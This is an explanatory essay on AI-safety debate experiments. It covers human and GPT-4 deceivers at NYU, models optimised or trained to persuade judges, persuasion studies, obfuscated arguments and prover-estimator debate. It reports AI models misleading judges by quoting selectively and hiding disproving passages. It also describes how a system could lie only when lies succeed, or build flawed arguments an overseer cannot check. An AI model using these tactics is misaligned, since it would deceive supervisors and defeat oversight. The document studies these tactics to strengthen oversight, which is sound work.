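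The GPT-4 consultant in the fourth transcript had the correct answer, so the transcript isn't an example of deception, but it does show how readily the model cooperated. When the judge told it to pretend to be a debater for the other side, it made the case and cited the line about disturbances. It never mentioned the invoice. The judge became 99% sure after several quotations about Pashkov's disguise and escape, which had little to do with the Cubans.

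### A GPT-4 consultant that did fool its judge

In one of the five random GPT-4 consultancies, the deception succeeded. In *The Spy in the Elevator*, people live in sealed buildings after an atomic war, and the question was why the main character never leaves his. The correct answer was fear of radiation. GPT-4 had to argue that he was locked in, and did so by describing a morning when a spy took over the lift, which explains at most why he couldn't get out that day.

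The judge demanded new evidence and threatened to vote against GPT-4 if it repeated itself. GPT-4 promised new evidence but again quoted a passage from its first speech. It used that passage in four of its nine speeches. When asked for a summary, it said that the building was isolated because of fears about radiation, and the judge's belief in the wrong answer fell to 1%.

That should have settled the question, but the judge kept going and returned to 50%. The judge's last question was whether radiation levels had already dropped by the time the man tried to take the lift. GPT-4 said that they had, though the man didn't know. He would therefore still have been afraid of the radiation, yet the judge put 80% on the wrong answer and stopped. The human consultant on *The Cool War* had won by hiding the decisive passage, whereas GPT-4 won after revealing the correct answer, because the judge reasoned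 their way out of it.

### Why was GPT-4 such a poor deceiver?

One possible reason was GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest, which judges learned to exploit. According to notes from the feedback sessions, a dishonest GPT-4 often revealed its dishonesty when a judge asked for a summary of the whole story or asked about the other answer. The notes also list scarce or irrelevant quotations as a sign of dishonesty, because the model was bad at presenting evidence misleadingly.

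Judges could come to rely on this too much. In a random consultancy about *Hagerty's Enzymes*, the judge ordered GPT-4 to argue for the opposite answer. GPT-4 replied that there was no evidence for that answer, and the judge accepted this, commenting "if you can lie then its all over". GPT-4 was telling the truth, but the standard advice to dishonest human consultants was to give the same reply.

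Training for honesty can't fully explain GPT-4's weakness as a deceiver, since honest GPT-4 debaters had many of the same faults, such as repeating quotations and missing obvious replies. Judges were also less accurate with honest GPT-4 consultants than with honest human consultants, although that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 seems to have been limited by weak debating skill as well as by reluctance to deceive.

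The prompt may have been part of the problem. Michael and colleagues say they may not have refined it enough to bring out the model's abilities. It gave GPT-4 the goal of convincing the judge and forbade it to concede, but didn't mention misleading anyone or holding back damaging passages. It also required that everything GPT-4 stated "must be supported by evidence and logical reasoning", which is difficult when defending a false answer. The human debaters had no rule about which tactics they could use. Better prompting probably would have helped, at least with later models. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael credited "appropriate prompting" when describing how well a different team's models had argued in 2024.

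But GPT-4 also failed to follow some clear instructions. The instruction not to reuse a quotation appeared twice in the prompt, yet about a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates was repetition. This suggests that it had trouble keeping track of so much text. Each prompt contained two complete example stories as well as the one under discussion, or about 19,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) before the arguments. Michael and colleagues didn't test a shorter prompt, so this explanation remains a guess.

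The human debaters also had far more practice. By the time GPT-4 joined in July, many of them had spent months debating these stories and learning from the results. GPT-4 started each session with the same two examples and no record of its earlier losses, while judges were sharing advice on how to catch it.

That advice may not have reached all the judges equally. In the statistical model that Michael and colleagues used to adjust for differences between judges, skill varied much more in GPT-4 consultancies than in any other setting. By its estimates, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right only about 52% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97%. In human consultancies, the range is roughly 60% to 86%. These figures are rough because the judges shared just 76 GPT-4 consultancies, but they fit the idea that some judges had learned how to question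 GPT-4 and others hadn't.

### The pilots with computer code

The group still hoped to replace its human deceivers. According to the slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* at the end of 2023, full demonstrations on graduate-level science questions would have to wait for better models. In 2024, members of the group tried computer code instead. They showed non-programmers a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output was correct. A model that understands code knows much more than such a judge, and the gap isn't limited to the contents of one short story.

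The first of two pilots used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on fairly easy problems. Its arguments for wrong answers were sometimes absurd. One problem applied a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" to the input "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0. A dishonest consultant defended the answer 1 by appealing to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. In one debate, the dishonest debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

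For the second pilot, the researchers chose harder problems and switched to Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic. The model refused to help if the prompt hinted at lying, so they removed every instruction that did. They also had another copy of the model falsify a step-by-step record of the program running, to give the dishonest side a concrete account to argue from. The arguments improved slightly but still contained obvious mistakes, including a claim that 14 is less than 5.

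The researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because they couldn't get either model to argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. The researchers didn't count the pilots as evidence against debate, because they thought an experiment about deception needs a consultant who often fools the judge, and theirs rarely did.

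By the same standard, the 2023 study's finding of no benefit from debate with GPT-4 is weak evidence about whether debate works. The dishonest GPT-4 consultant failed 87% of the time, so it posed little of the danger that debate is supposed to prevent. The dishonest people posed a more serious problem.

The code judges mostly caught the models through contradictions. One judge, unsure of the answer, believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right, but a consistent liar would have passed the same test.

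### Did more skill help debate and hurt consultancy?

Michael and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a weak debater and people as skilled ones. From this comparison, they argued that as debaters and consultants become more skilled, judges become more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. If this trend continued with more capable AI systems, debate would become more useful as the need for oversight grew.

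The averages fit the claim. With people in place of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. But neither change is statistically significant (p is about 0.2 for debates and 0.3 for consultancies), and Michael and colleagues report no significant difference between the GPT-4 and human settings. The claim also depends on the two changes together. Debate had a 10-point advantage over consultancy with people and a 2-point disadvantage with GPT-4. A 12-point swing like this would arise about 13% of the time if the true advantage were the same for both.

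Even if the swing is real, skill may not have caused it. The human debaters differed from GPT-4 in their training, practice, ability to follow a long story and willingness to mislead. A model could get better at reasoning and still give away the answer whenever a judge asked for a summary. The judges also had months of experience with human debaters before they judged GPT-4.

The result for consultancy also depends on how many consultants were dishonest. People were more convincing than GPT-4 in both roles, so judges were 13 points more accurate with honest people than with honest GPT-4 consultants, and 27 points less accurate with dishonest ones. Let d be the share of consultants who are dishonest. Using the percentages in the first table, the judge's accuracy is

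0.87(1 − d) + 0.60d = 0.87 − 0.27d with people,

0.74(1 − d) + 0.87d = 0.74 + 0.13d with GPT-4.

Greater skill makes consultancy worse only when the damage done by better liars outweighs the benefit of better honest advice. The two are equal when d, the share of consultants who are dishonest, is roughly 0.33. In the experiment, d was about one half, so the more skilled consultants did more harm than good. If fewer than a third had been dishonest, consultancy would have improved with skill, based on the same figures.

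A fairer test would make one kind of debater more persuasive and change nothing else. The researchers couldn't easily do that with people, each of whom had taken the deceptive role only about ten times. It is much easier with language models, and Khan and colleagues did it in 2024 by optimising models for persuasiveness.

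## Can a model optimised to persuade replace the human deceiver?

A language model can partly replace the human deceiver, because it can now do much of what the human deceivers did when nobody was there to contradict them. Models have steered people towards false answers more often than paid human persuaders did, and have out-argued debate champions in text conversations about politics. The harder part of the role was defending a wrong answer against an honest opponent who had read the same story. The 2024 experiments that optimised models for that role used models on both sides, so they don't show how well a model would do against a person.

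### Picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments

Khan and colleagues made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive without retraining it by using best-of-N sampling, which means generating N versions of a text and keeping the best one. In each round of their main experiment with human judges, the debater wrote 16 arguments for its assigned answer, and software checked the quotations against the story. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story, read each argument beside a stock reply from the other side and estimated how likely it was to choose the debater's answer. The argument with the highest estimate went to the judge.

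Both sides went through the same selection, with nearly the same prompt. The selector could see which quotations were genuine but had no other way to tell a true argument from a misleading one.

To find out which side benefited from persuasive skill, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection or revision. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Each debater received two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

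1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A rating lead of 141 points means winning about 69% of the time. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and the gap was wider among the more persuasive ones, so in debates skill helped the right side more than the wrong side.

In consultancies, the wrong side gained more from selection. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left less room for improvement. Their data from debates fit this explanation. The selector's persuasiveness ratings varied more across the 16 arguments for a wrong answer than across those for a correct one, so there were more weak arguments to discard.

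All of these measurements used models as judges, and the evidence from human judges is much more limited. Before the main experiment, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller trials with people, the first of which used no selection. Accuracy in debates where the judge couldn't ask questions stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. There is no obvious sign that selecting from 16 arguments made debates easier or harder for people to judge, although the questions and prompts changed from trial to trial, which could hide a modest effect.

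People were less accurate judging debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. That fits the claim that skilled debaters help the judge, but a stronger model also reads and reasons better, so persuasiveness may not be the cause. The two models also gave very similar results with human judges, even though their Elo ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive. If so, the selector was picking the lies most likely to fool GPT-4-Turbo. The NYU deceivers, by contrast, could see a human judge's probabilities after every turn and adjust to them.

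### How often did the optimised consultants fool people?

The error analysis by Khan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often dishonest consultants won. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of those mistakes the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. About half of the consultants were dishonest, so they won at least 0.74 × 22% ÷ 0.5, or about 33%, of their consultancies. If every mistake involved a dishonest consultant, they won about 44%.

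The human deceivers in the NYU experiment won about 40% of the time, while plain GPT-4 won only 13%. By this estimate, within months of that experiment an optimised model was fooling judges about as often as skilled people did. The comparison is loose because the judges and questions were different. In about half of the consultancies, another model asked the questions and the human judge only read the transcript.

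These consultants also won in the same way as the human consultants. Khan and colleagues describe the model consultants quoting passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding the ones that would have disproved it.

When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest side its own prompt, with tips on deception, the model would often admit to defending the wrong answer. They therefore gave both sides the same instructions and told neither that its answer was wrong. Even a small change in wording could make the model concede on another 3% of questions. Judges look more accurate when a deceiver concedes, so the researchers tuned their prompts to win debates and ignored judges' accuracy.

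### Training a debater against a judge

Arnesen and colleagues went further and changed the model itself. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate existing debates. These included the debates between the NYU participants, so the model learned partly from the human deceivers' arguments.

The model then debated copies of itself. For a given point in a debate, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers let the debate run on from each speech and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side's answer. This confidence was the reward, r. Training then made the better speech more likely, using a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of outputs. The model's target for how strongly to prefer speech y₀ to speech y₁ was

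σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁)),

where σ again gives a probability and γ sets how much a difference in reward matters. If γ were 10, and the two speeches left the judge at 70% and 50%, the target would be σ(2), or 88%. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it had started.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, which is how the NYU team had scored people. The model trained this way won only 41% of its debates against the model rewarded with plain confidence. The choice of reward affects what kind of lying the training produces, because the logarithmic score penalises a bold lie that fails much more heavily than plain confidence does.

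The same model trained in both roles, defending correct answers in some debates and wrong ones in others. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after training, so the dishonest copy won 4 points less often. It may still have become a better liar, since its opponent had also improved. In consultancies, where the model has no opponent, more persuasive models didn't make the judge more accurate.

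The judge throughout was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human judges' verdicts from the two earlier experiments, partly because the model agreed with the consultant 72% of the time without this training. The training should have brought it closer to a human judge, but its verdicts alone can't establish whether the trained deceiver would have fooled a person.

Training a model to imitate people, without the self-play stage, seems to help less. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the winners' speeches from the NYU debates, and it did better than the original GPT-3.5 but worse than Claude 2.0. Honest debaters had won 84% of those debates, so the model presumably trained mostly on defences of correct answers and learned little about deception from them.

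### Why 88% and 84% don't make a fair comparison

Human judges chose correctly in 88% of the debates between optimised models and in 84% of the debates between people. The two sets of debates differed in too many other ways for this gap to show that the models were slightly worse deceivers.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid annotators and kept as judges the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best, while the NYU judges were also debaters. The models argued for three rounds, with a target of 100 words per argument, whereas the NYU judges chose when to stop. The main experiment with models used only 47 questions, and the researchers checked each one by hand, which should have removed some of the flawed questions that gave human deceivers a few of their wins. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance (p is roughly 0.2, treating every verdict as independent).

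Even with the same judges and questions, comparing the two figures wouldn't isolate the deceiver's skill, because the honest debater changed too. In the model debates that judges got wrong, the honest model had chosen its quotations poorly 67% of the time and hadn't responded properly to its opponent 26% of the time, so the dishonest model was often beating a weak opponent. Against a skilled person arguing honestly, it might have won less often or just as often.

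### People and a model steering the same quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people and a model the same deceptive task. They recruited 1,242 people online, 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. The quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some quiz-takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and the rest chatted with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

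Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz-taker chose the answer they were promoting. The quiz-takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz-takers chose the false answer it promoted | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Quiz-takers chose the correct answer it promoted | 85.1% | 88.6% |
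| Fall in accuracy when it promoted false answers | 7.8 points | 15.1 points |

The last row shows the change in accuracy relative to people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% right. Many quiz-takers would have chosen the false answer anyway, so the fall in accuracy is a better measure of deception than the first row. Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted, with no training or selection aimed at persuasion, so deceiving people in this setting didn't require the methods of Khan or Arnesen. Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3. On the question types used in both experiments, quiz-takers followed DeepSeek to a false answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders. But the data on human persuaders came from the first experiment, so quiz-takers weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek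 or a human.

The human persuaders in the quiz were probably much weaker than the NYU deceivers. The quiz persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. The NYU consultants, many of them competitive debaters, wrote about 1,000 characters in a single round. Claude beat the quiz persuaders, which shows that a model can outdo ordinary people who have a modest financial incentive.

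Claude became less convincing as the quiz went on, while human persuaders showed no such decline. The drop was larger when Claude was promoting false answers, with quiz-takers following it about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question. If both Claude's and the human persuaders' trends were straight lines, Claude's lead on false answers would have shrunk from about 17 points on the first question to about 3 on the tenth.

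The likely reason is that quiz-takers noticed Claude was misleading them. After staying at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the other one, quiz-takers followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Claude's style may have given it away, since its messages repeated rhetorical patterns more than people's did. This matters for oversight because a supervisor would question the same system many times. Most deception experiments, including the NYU debates, treat each question as a fresh start, although NYU judges did learn some general signs of a dishonest GPT-4.

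### Debate champions against newer models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a much higher human standard in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They competed to be the most persuasive against recent models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which the researchers had told to persuade by providing information.

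The debaters and the models argued for contested opinions, not assigned falsehoods. Each audience member rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or a model, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody argued for the other side. The positions had no official right answer, so changing someone's mind didn't count as deceiving them.

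| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Models in the first experiment | About 12.9 points |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise with the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in persuasiveness could easily have been due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the models.

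The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to human length and speed, the models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, and the 95% interval for the difference extended less than two points in either direction.

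The NYU debates limited speeches to roughly 125 words and let debaters take their time, which would remove most of a model's advantage in volume. The experiment with slower models therefore gives a better idea of how a current model might perform there, and it suggests the model would be about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion. That is still a guess, because arguing for a policy differs from hiding the passage that disproves an answer.

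A program checked the factual claims in each of the experiment's conversations, and some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders. Listeners' impressions of whether a persuader had lied were almost uncorrelated with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Unlike these listeners, judges in the NYU experiment had the protection of certified quotes and, in debates, of an opponent who knew the text.

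### Experiments without an assigned liar

Some recent debate research no longer assigns wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model solve a programming problem or visual puzzle and argue for its solution. A critic then decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The debaters included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

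Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models, mostly by making it 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. But the models produced those wrong solutions by mistake, so they had no incentive to hide the step that disproved them. The results therefore don't show how well these models would defend a deliberately false answer.

Elasky and colleagues deliberately avoided assigning positions, arguing that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. This objection is fair if the aim is to compare ways of checking ordinary model outputs, but less convincing if the aim is to prepare for a system that tries to mislead its supervisor, because the forced defence of a wrong answer is then what needs testing.

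Their finding about rebuttals has a similar limit. Removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. At NYU, the prospect of a reply was supposed to discourage lying, but that effect can't appear when nobody has been told to defend a falsehood.

### Which parts of the role can a model take over?

The missing comparison is easier to see when the experiments stand side by side.

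| Experiment | Assigned false answers | Honest opponent | Judge or audience | People and models in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | A model, in debates | People and models | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | A copy of the same model, in debates | A model | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | None | People | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | None | People | Yes |
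| Elasky and colleagues | No | A critic that chose its own side | Models | No |

A model can now reasonably replace a person in experiments on a lone dishonest adviser. It can promote a false answer effectively, and its success doesn't depend on finding talented recruits. A model is also better for studying how persuasive skill affects a judge, because researchers can vary the number of arguments it selects from while keeping everything else the same.

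Models also make much larger experiments possible. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in just over a thousand hours, or about ten minutes each. An NYU debate took two person-hours. Every judge saw a newly generated transcript.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can defend a wrong answer better than a skilled person can against the same honest opponent. A direct test could keep the NYU rules, judges and honest human debaters, and have a person defend the wrong answer in half of the debates and a current model defend it in the other half. With the same honest debaters in both halves, the test could distinguish a better deceiver from a weaker opponent, which the 2024 experiments couldn't do.

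The test would also need to run over many questions with the same judges. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, which suggests a model could win early debates and then lose its advantage once judges recognised its habits. A model trained on those later debates might learn to change its habits, but Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their model for one debate at a time.

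## Where do human deceivers fall short as stand-ins for a superhuman adversary?

The people who argued for wrong answers at NYU fell short of a superhuman adversary mainly because they had little time to search for winning strategies and because they lied about stories that their opponents could check line by line. Both shortfalls probably make debate look safer than it would be against a much more capable system. Some other differences, such as who decided when to deceive, have more mixed effects.

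### Too few attempts to find the best lie

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest debater might have ways to win that none of their participants discovered. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy partly reflects weak debating by the deceivers.

The researchers had hoped that practice would bring both sides close to a Nash equilibrium. For example, deceivers might begin by cutting quotations short, until judges learn to ask for the next few lines. Deceivers might then choose passages whose next few lines are harmless, and judges might start asking about other parts of the story. If this continues long enough, neither side can improve further, and the deceivers' win rate measures how much protection debate gives. Before then, the win rate partly reflects which side has learned faster.

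The NYU participants had little chance to get that far. On average, each defended the wrong answer in about eight debates and won one or two. If a debater tried two tactics in four debates each, and one had a 16% chance of winning and the other 32%, the better tactic would produce more wins only about 55% of the time. Debaters also saw the judge's probabilities after each turn, but the story, opponent and judge kept changing, which made it hard to tell what had worked.

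Human deceivers might never have tried a rare but powerful tactic. A tactic that occurs to a deceiver once in 500 attempts had only about a one in three chance of appearing in the experiment's 200 or so. A model that practised in 100,000 debates would almost certainly find it, and training would reward the model for using it again.

Michael and colleagues think finding strong dishonest strategies will take much more optimisation, which may be practical only with AI debaters. They also warn researchers not to weaken the dishonest side during training, for example by using only models already trained to be helpful and honest. Otherwise, a strong dishonest strategy might first appear in a far more capable system, before honest debaters have learned to counter it.

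The honest debaters were also still learning, so more practice could have moved the 84% in either direction. If they had more room to improve than the deceivers, debate is safer than it looks, but if the deceivers had more, a developer might trust a protocol that later fails.

### Nobody counted the deceivers' mistakes

The NYU error analysis can't show which side had more room to improve, because it covers only the 24 debates judges got wrong and has no category for a mistake by the deceiver. In the 130 or so debates judges got right, a deceiver could have missed a winning argument without anyone recording it.

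This weakens the claim that debate will improve as debaters become more skilled. In 11 of the 24 debates that deceivers won, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. If better play had won all 11 for the honest side, judges would have been right about 92% of the time. But if deceivers also missed a winning move in 11 of the debates they lost, or about one in twelve, correcting both sides' mistakes would leave accuracy unchanged. If they missed a winning move in a fifth of the debates they lost, accuracy after both corrections would be about 75%.

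Some deceivers clearly did make mistakes, such as the one who gave up in the debate about *The Princess and the Physicist*.

Michael and colleagues explain that such mistakes are hard to count because someone would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have refuted it.

The feedback forms are a more practical starting point, because debaters rated how much good evidence the story contained for each side and how well each side had used it. These ratings could identify debates in which the deceiver had good evidence but used it poorly. A new deceiver could then take over one of these debates partway through, with a new judge, to test whether better arguments changed the verdict.

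### A short story is easy to check

An honest debater at NYU who suspected a false claim could search the story and quote the lines that disproved it. Deceivers could not invent a sentence and present it as a certified quote. A superhuman system might mislead people about a body of research too large for anyone to read, or cite an experiment that nobody else has run.

An honest AI debater could know as much as a deceptive one, but it would still have to convince the judge. In the NYU experiments, a few short quotations were usually enough to do that. Michael and colleagues point out that some knowledge may be harder to break into short pieces of evidence. An expert who has seen thousands of cases, for example, may recognise a pattern without being able to explain it. If the correct answer depends on such knowledge, the honest debater has nothing to quote, while the deceiver can offer a simple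 explanation that sounds right.

Michael and colleagues suggest giving judges other kinds of evidence they can trust. Someone could run the program in a debate about a computer program, and debaters might propose an experiment when the debate is about an unsettled scientific question. Such evidence would restore some of the protection that certified quotes gave, but an experiment can take months.

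The story task also made deception easier in one respect, because NYU judges had no source except the debate, whereas someone supervising an AI system could look up facts or ask a colleague. On balance, though, the task probably made honest debaters look stronger than they would on harder questions, because they could read the whole story in about half an hour.

### Judges who had played the deceiver

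Many of the judges had chosen misleading quotations themselves when they debated, so they could recognise the trick when someone else used it. Ordinary supervisors would probably have been easier to fool.

Skill seems to have varied a lot even among these judges. The better half were each right in at least 90% of their human debates. Some of them may have been lucky, because the average participant judged only about eight.

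Michael and colleagues expect any real debate system to use skilled, specially trained judges, so experienced judges are a reasonable choice for an experiment. But these judges' experience was with human tricks. No human can imitate a system that reasons better than any person, so this kind of experience may not prepare future judges to recognise such a system's tactics.

### Deceivers who couldn't choose when to lie

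The NYU deceivers defended a wrong answer whenever the software assigned them one. They were competing for a place on a leaderboard, and judges knew how often to expect a wrong answer. A system with its own reasons to deceive could tell the truth for months and lie only when the lie mattered and was likely to work. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude lost influence after people caught it promoting false answers. A system that rarely lied would give people fewer chances to catch it.

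A deceiver that can choose when to lie could succeed far more often without being any better at lying. Human consultants won about 40% of the time when they had to defend a wrong answer. If lying worked 90% of the time on three questions out of ten and 19% of the time on the other seven, the average would also be about 40%. A consultant who could choose when to lie would do so only on the first group of questions, and 90% of those lies would succeed.

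Assigning sides does keep a protocol from scoring well just because the model chose to defend the correct answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The protocol would therefore get excellent test results even though it provides no oversight.

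They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards a system for telling the truth. Their measure is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the system's answer when the system argues for the truth, and p(false) is the equivalent when it argues for a falsehood. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, the difference is about 0.29. To calculate it, researchers need someone to argue for the falsehood, whether or not current systems would choose to.

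Win rates give a rough version of this measure for the NYU experiment. Honest debaters won 84% of the time and dishonest ones 16%, a gap of 68 percentage points. For consultants, the figures were 87% and 40%, a gap of 47 points. So honesty was an advantage under both protocols, and a bigger one in debates. These averages can't show whether it was an advantage on every question, which is what matters if a system can choose when to lie.

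### Physics debates at OpenAI

Earlier debates at OpenAI give a reason to doubt that the NYU deceivers, despite their handicaps, did nearly as well as any deceiver could. In those debates, people arguing for wrong answers found a strategy that honest debaters could not reliably answer.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their team's work in the second half of 2019, in which debaters argued about short, confusing physics questions in front of judges who didn't know the subject well. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

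The early debates, in which people could write whatever they liked, didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could interact with the debaters. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case.

They also exploited ambiguous words. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over the side of the tub. The debater could claim to mean the ice alone if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, or the ice and the air together if the opponent denied that the water would spill.

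The team responded with stricter rules. Each round had to focus on one disputed claim, and debaters could cross-examine each other about what their earlier statements meant. But these rules couldn't help an honest debater who didn't know which claim to dispute.

In one debate, about how far water would squirt from two pipes, Beth Barnes played both sides. She believed that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

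*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, described the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step, although both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Their method also works in formal logic. To defend a false answer F, the deceiver picks a claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second statement is false, and if A is false, only the first is. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which statement is wrong. The deceiver can keep splitting the statements in a similar way, into four, then eight, then sixteen, only one of which is false.

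Barnes and Christiano give no win rates for this strategy, and they say its value was less clear in ordinary free-text debates, where deceivers already had plenty of other tactics. In the comments under the post, a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Someone from the project said they hadn't done so systematically, and suggested that people might not naturally be very good at the strategy even if AI systems could use it.

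### A 20-step argument with one faulty step

Suppose a deceiver presents a 20-step argument whose conclusion follows only if every step is true, and exactly one step is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong because they have checked it another way, but neither can tell which step is false.

If the honest debater has to dispute one of the 20 steps without knowing which is faulty, the chance of choosing the right one is 5%. The other 95% of the time, the judge examines a sound step, finds nothing wrong and has a reason to trust the deceiver. The honest debater can truthfully say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a correct 20-step argument.

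The judge could also check several steps at random. The table is for a judge who starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one faulty step.

| Steps checked without finding an error | Chance that a faulty argument would get this far | Judge's belief that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 51% |
| 5 | 75% | 57% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 15 | 25% | 80% |
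| 18 | 10% | 91% |

The judge has to check 18 of the 20 steps to become 90% confident, so the debate saves almost no work. Real arguments can be much longer. Barnes and Christiano sketched correct arguments for some of the physics questions, and two of the sketches reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in.

This undermines the analogy with complexity theory that made debate look powerful in 2018. The analogy depends on debaters having unlimited computing power, so that they can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano say that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater could write out a complete proof that a judge could check with a small chance of error.

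Michael and colleagues at NYU report that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant obstacle in their debates, and they listed a confusing debate as a cause in only one of the 24 cases where the judge was wrong. They note that their debates differed from OpenAI's in several ways, including questions from the judge and the use of quotations.

The stories may explain more of the NYU result. An honest debater who doubted a claim could reread the relevant pages, so deceivers couldn't easily build an argument that was too long to check. We can therefore infer very little from that result about questions where checking is hard.

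Michael and colleagues suggest that, as a fallback in confusing debates, judges could decide in favour of an answer only when a debater has positively proved it. That would stop an obfuscated argument from winning, but it would give up much of the benefit of having an opponent, since judges could no longer trust a claim just because a well-informed opponent had failed to refute it.

### Prover-estimator debate

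Another solution is to stop requiring the honest side to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one debater, the prover, breaks an argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be true. The prover then picks a step and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that step until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to check.

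The prover gains points for correctly saying which way the estimator is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In the 20-step example, the estimator can give every step a 95% chance of being true while still insisting that one of them is false. Suppose the prover picks a step, says that 95% is too low, and the judge checks it straight away. The step is true 19 times out of 20, and the prover gains 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The other time, the step is false and the prover loses 0.95. The prover's average gain is

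0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 95% is too high. A dishonest prover can't benefit from a hidden flaw without knowing where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing much on average against any dishonest prover, with effort comparable to the prover's. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of steps presented at once, so each round can contain only a few.

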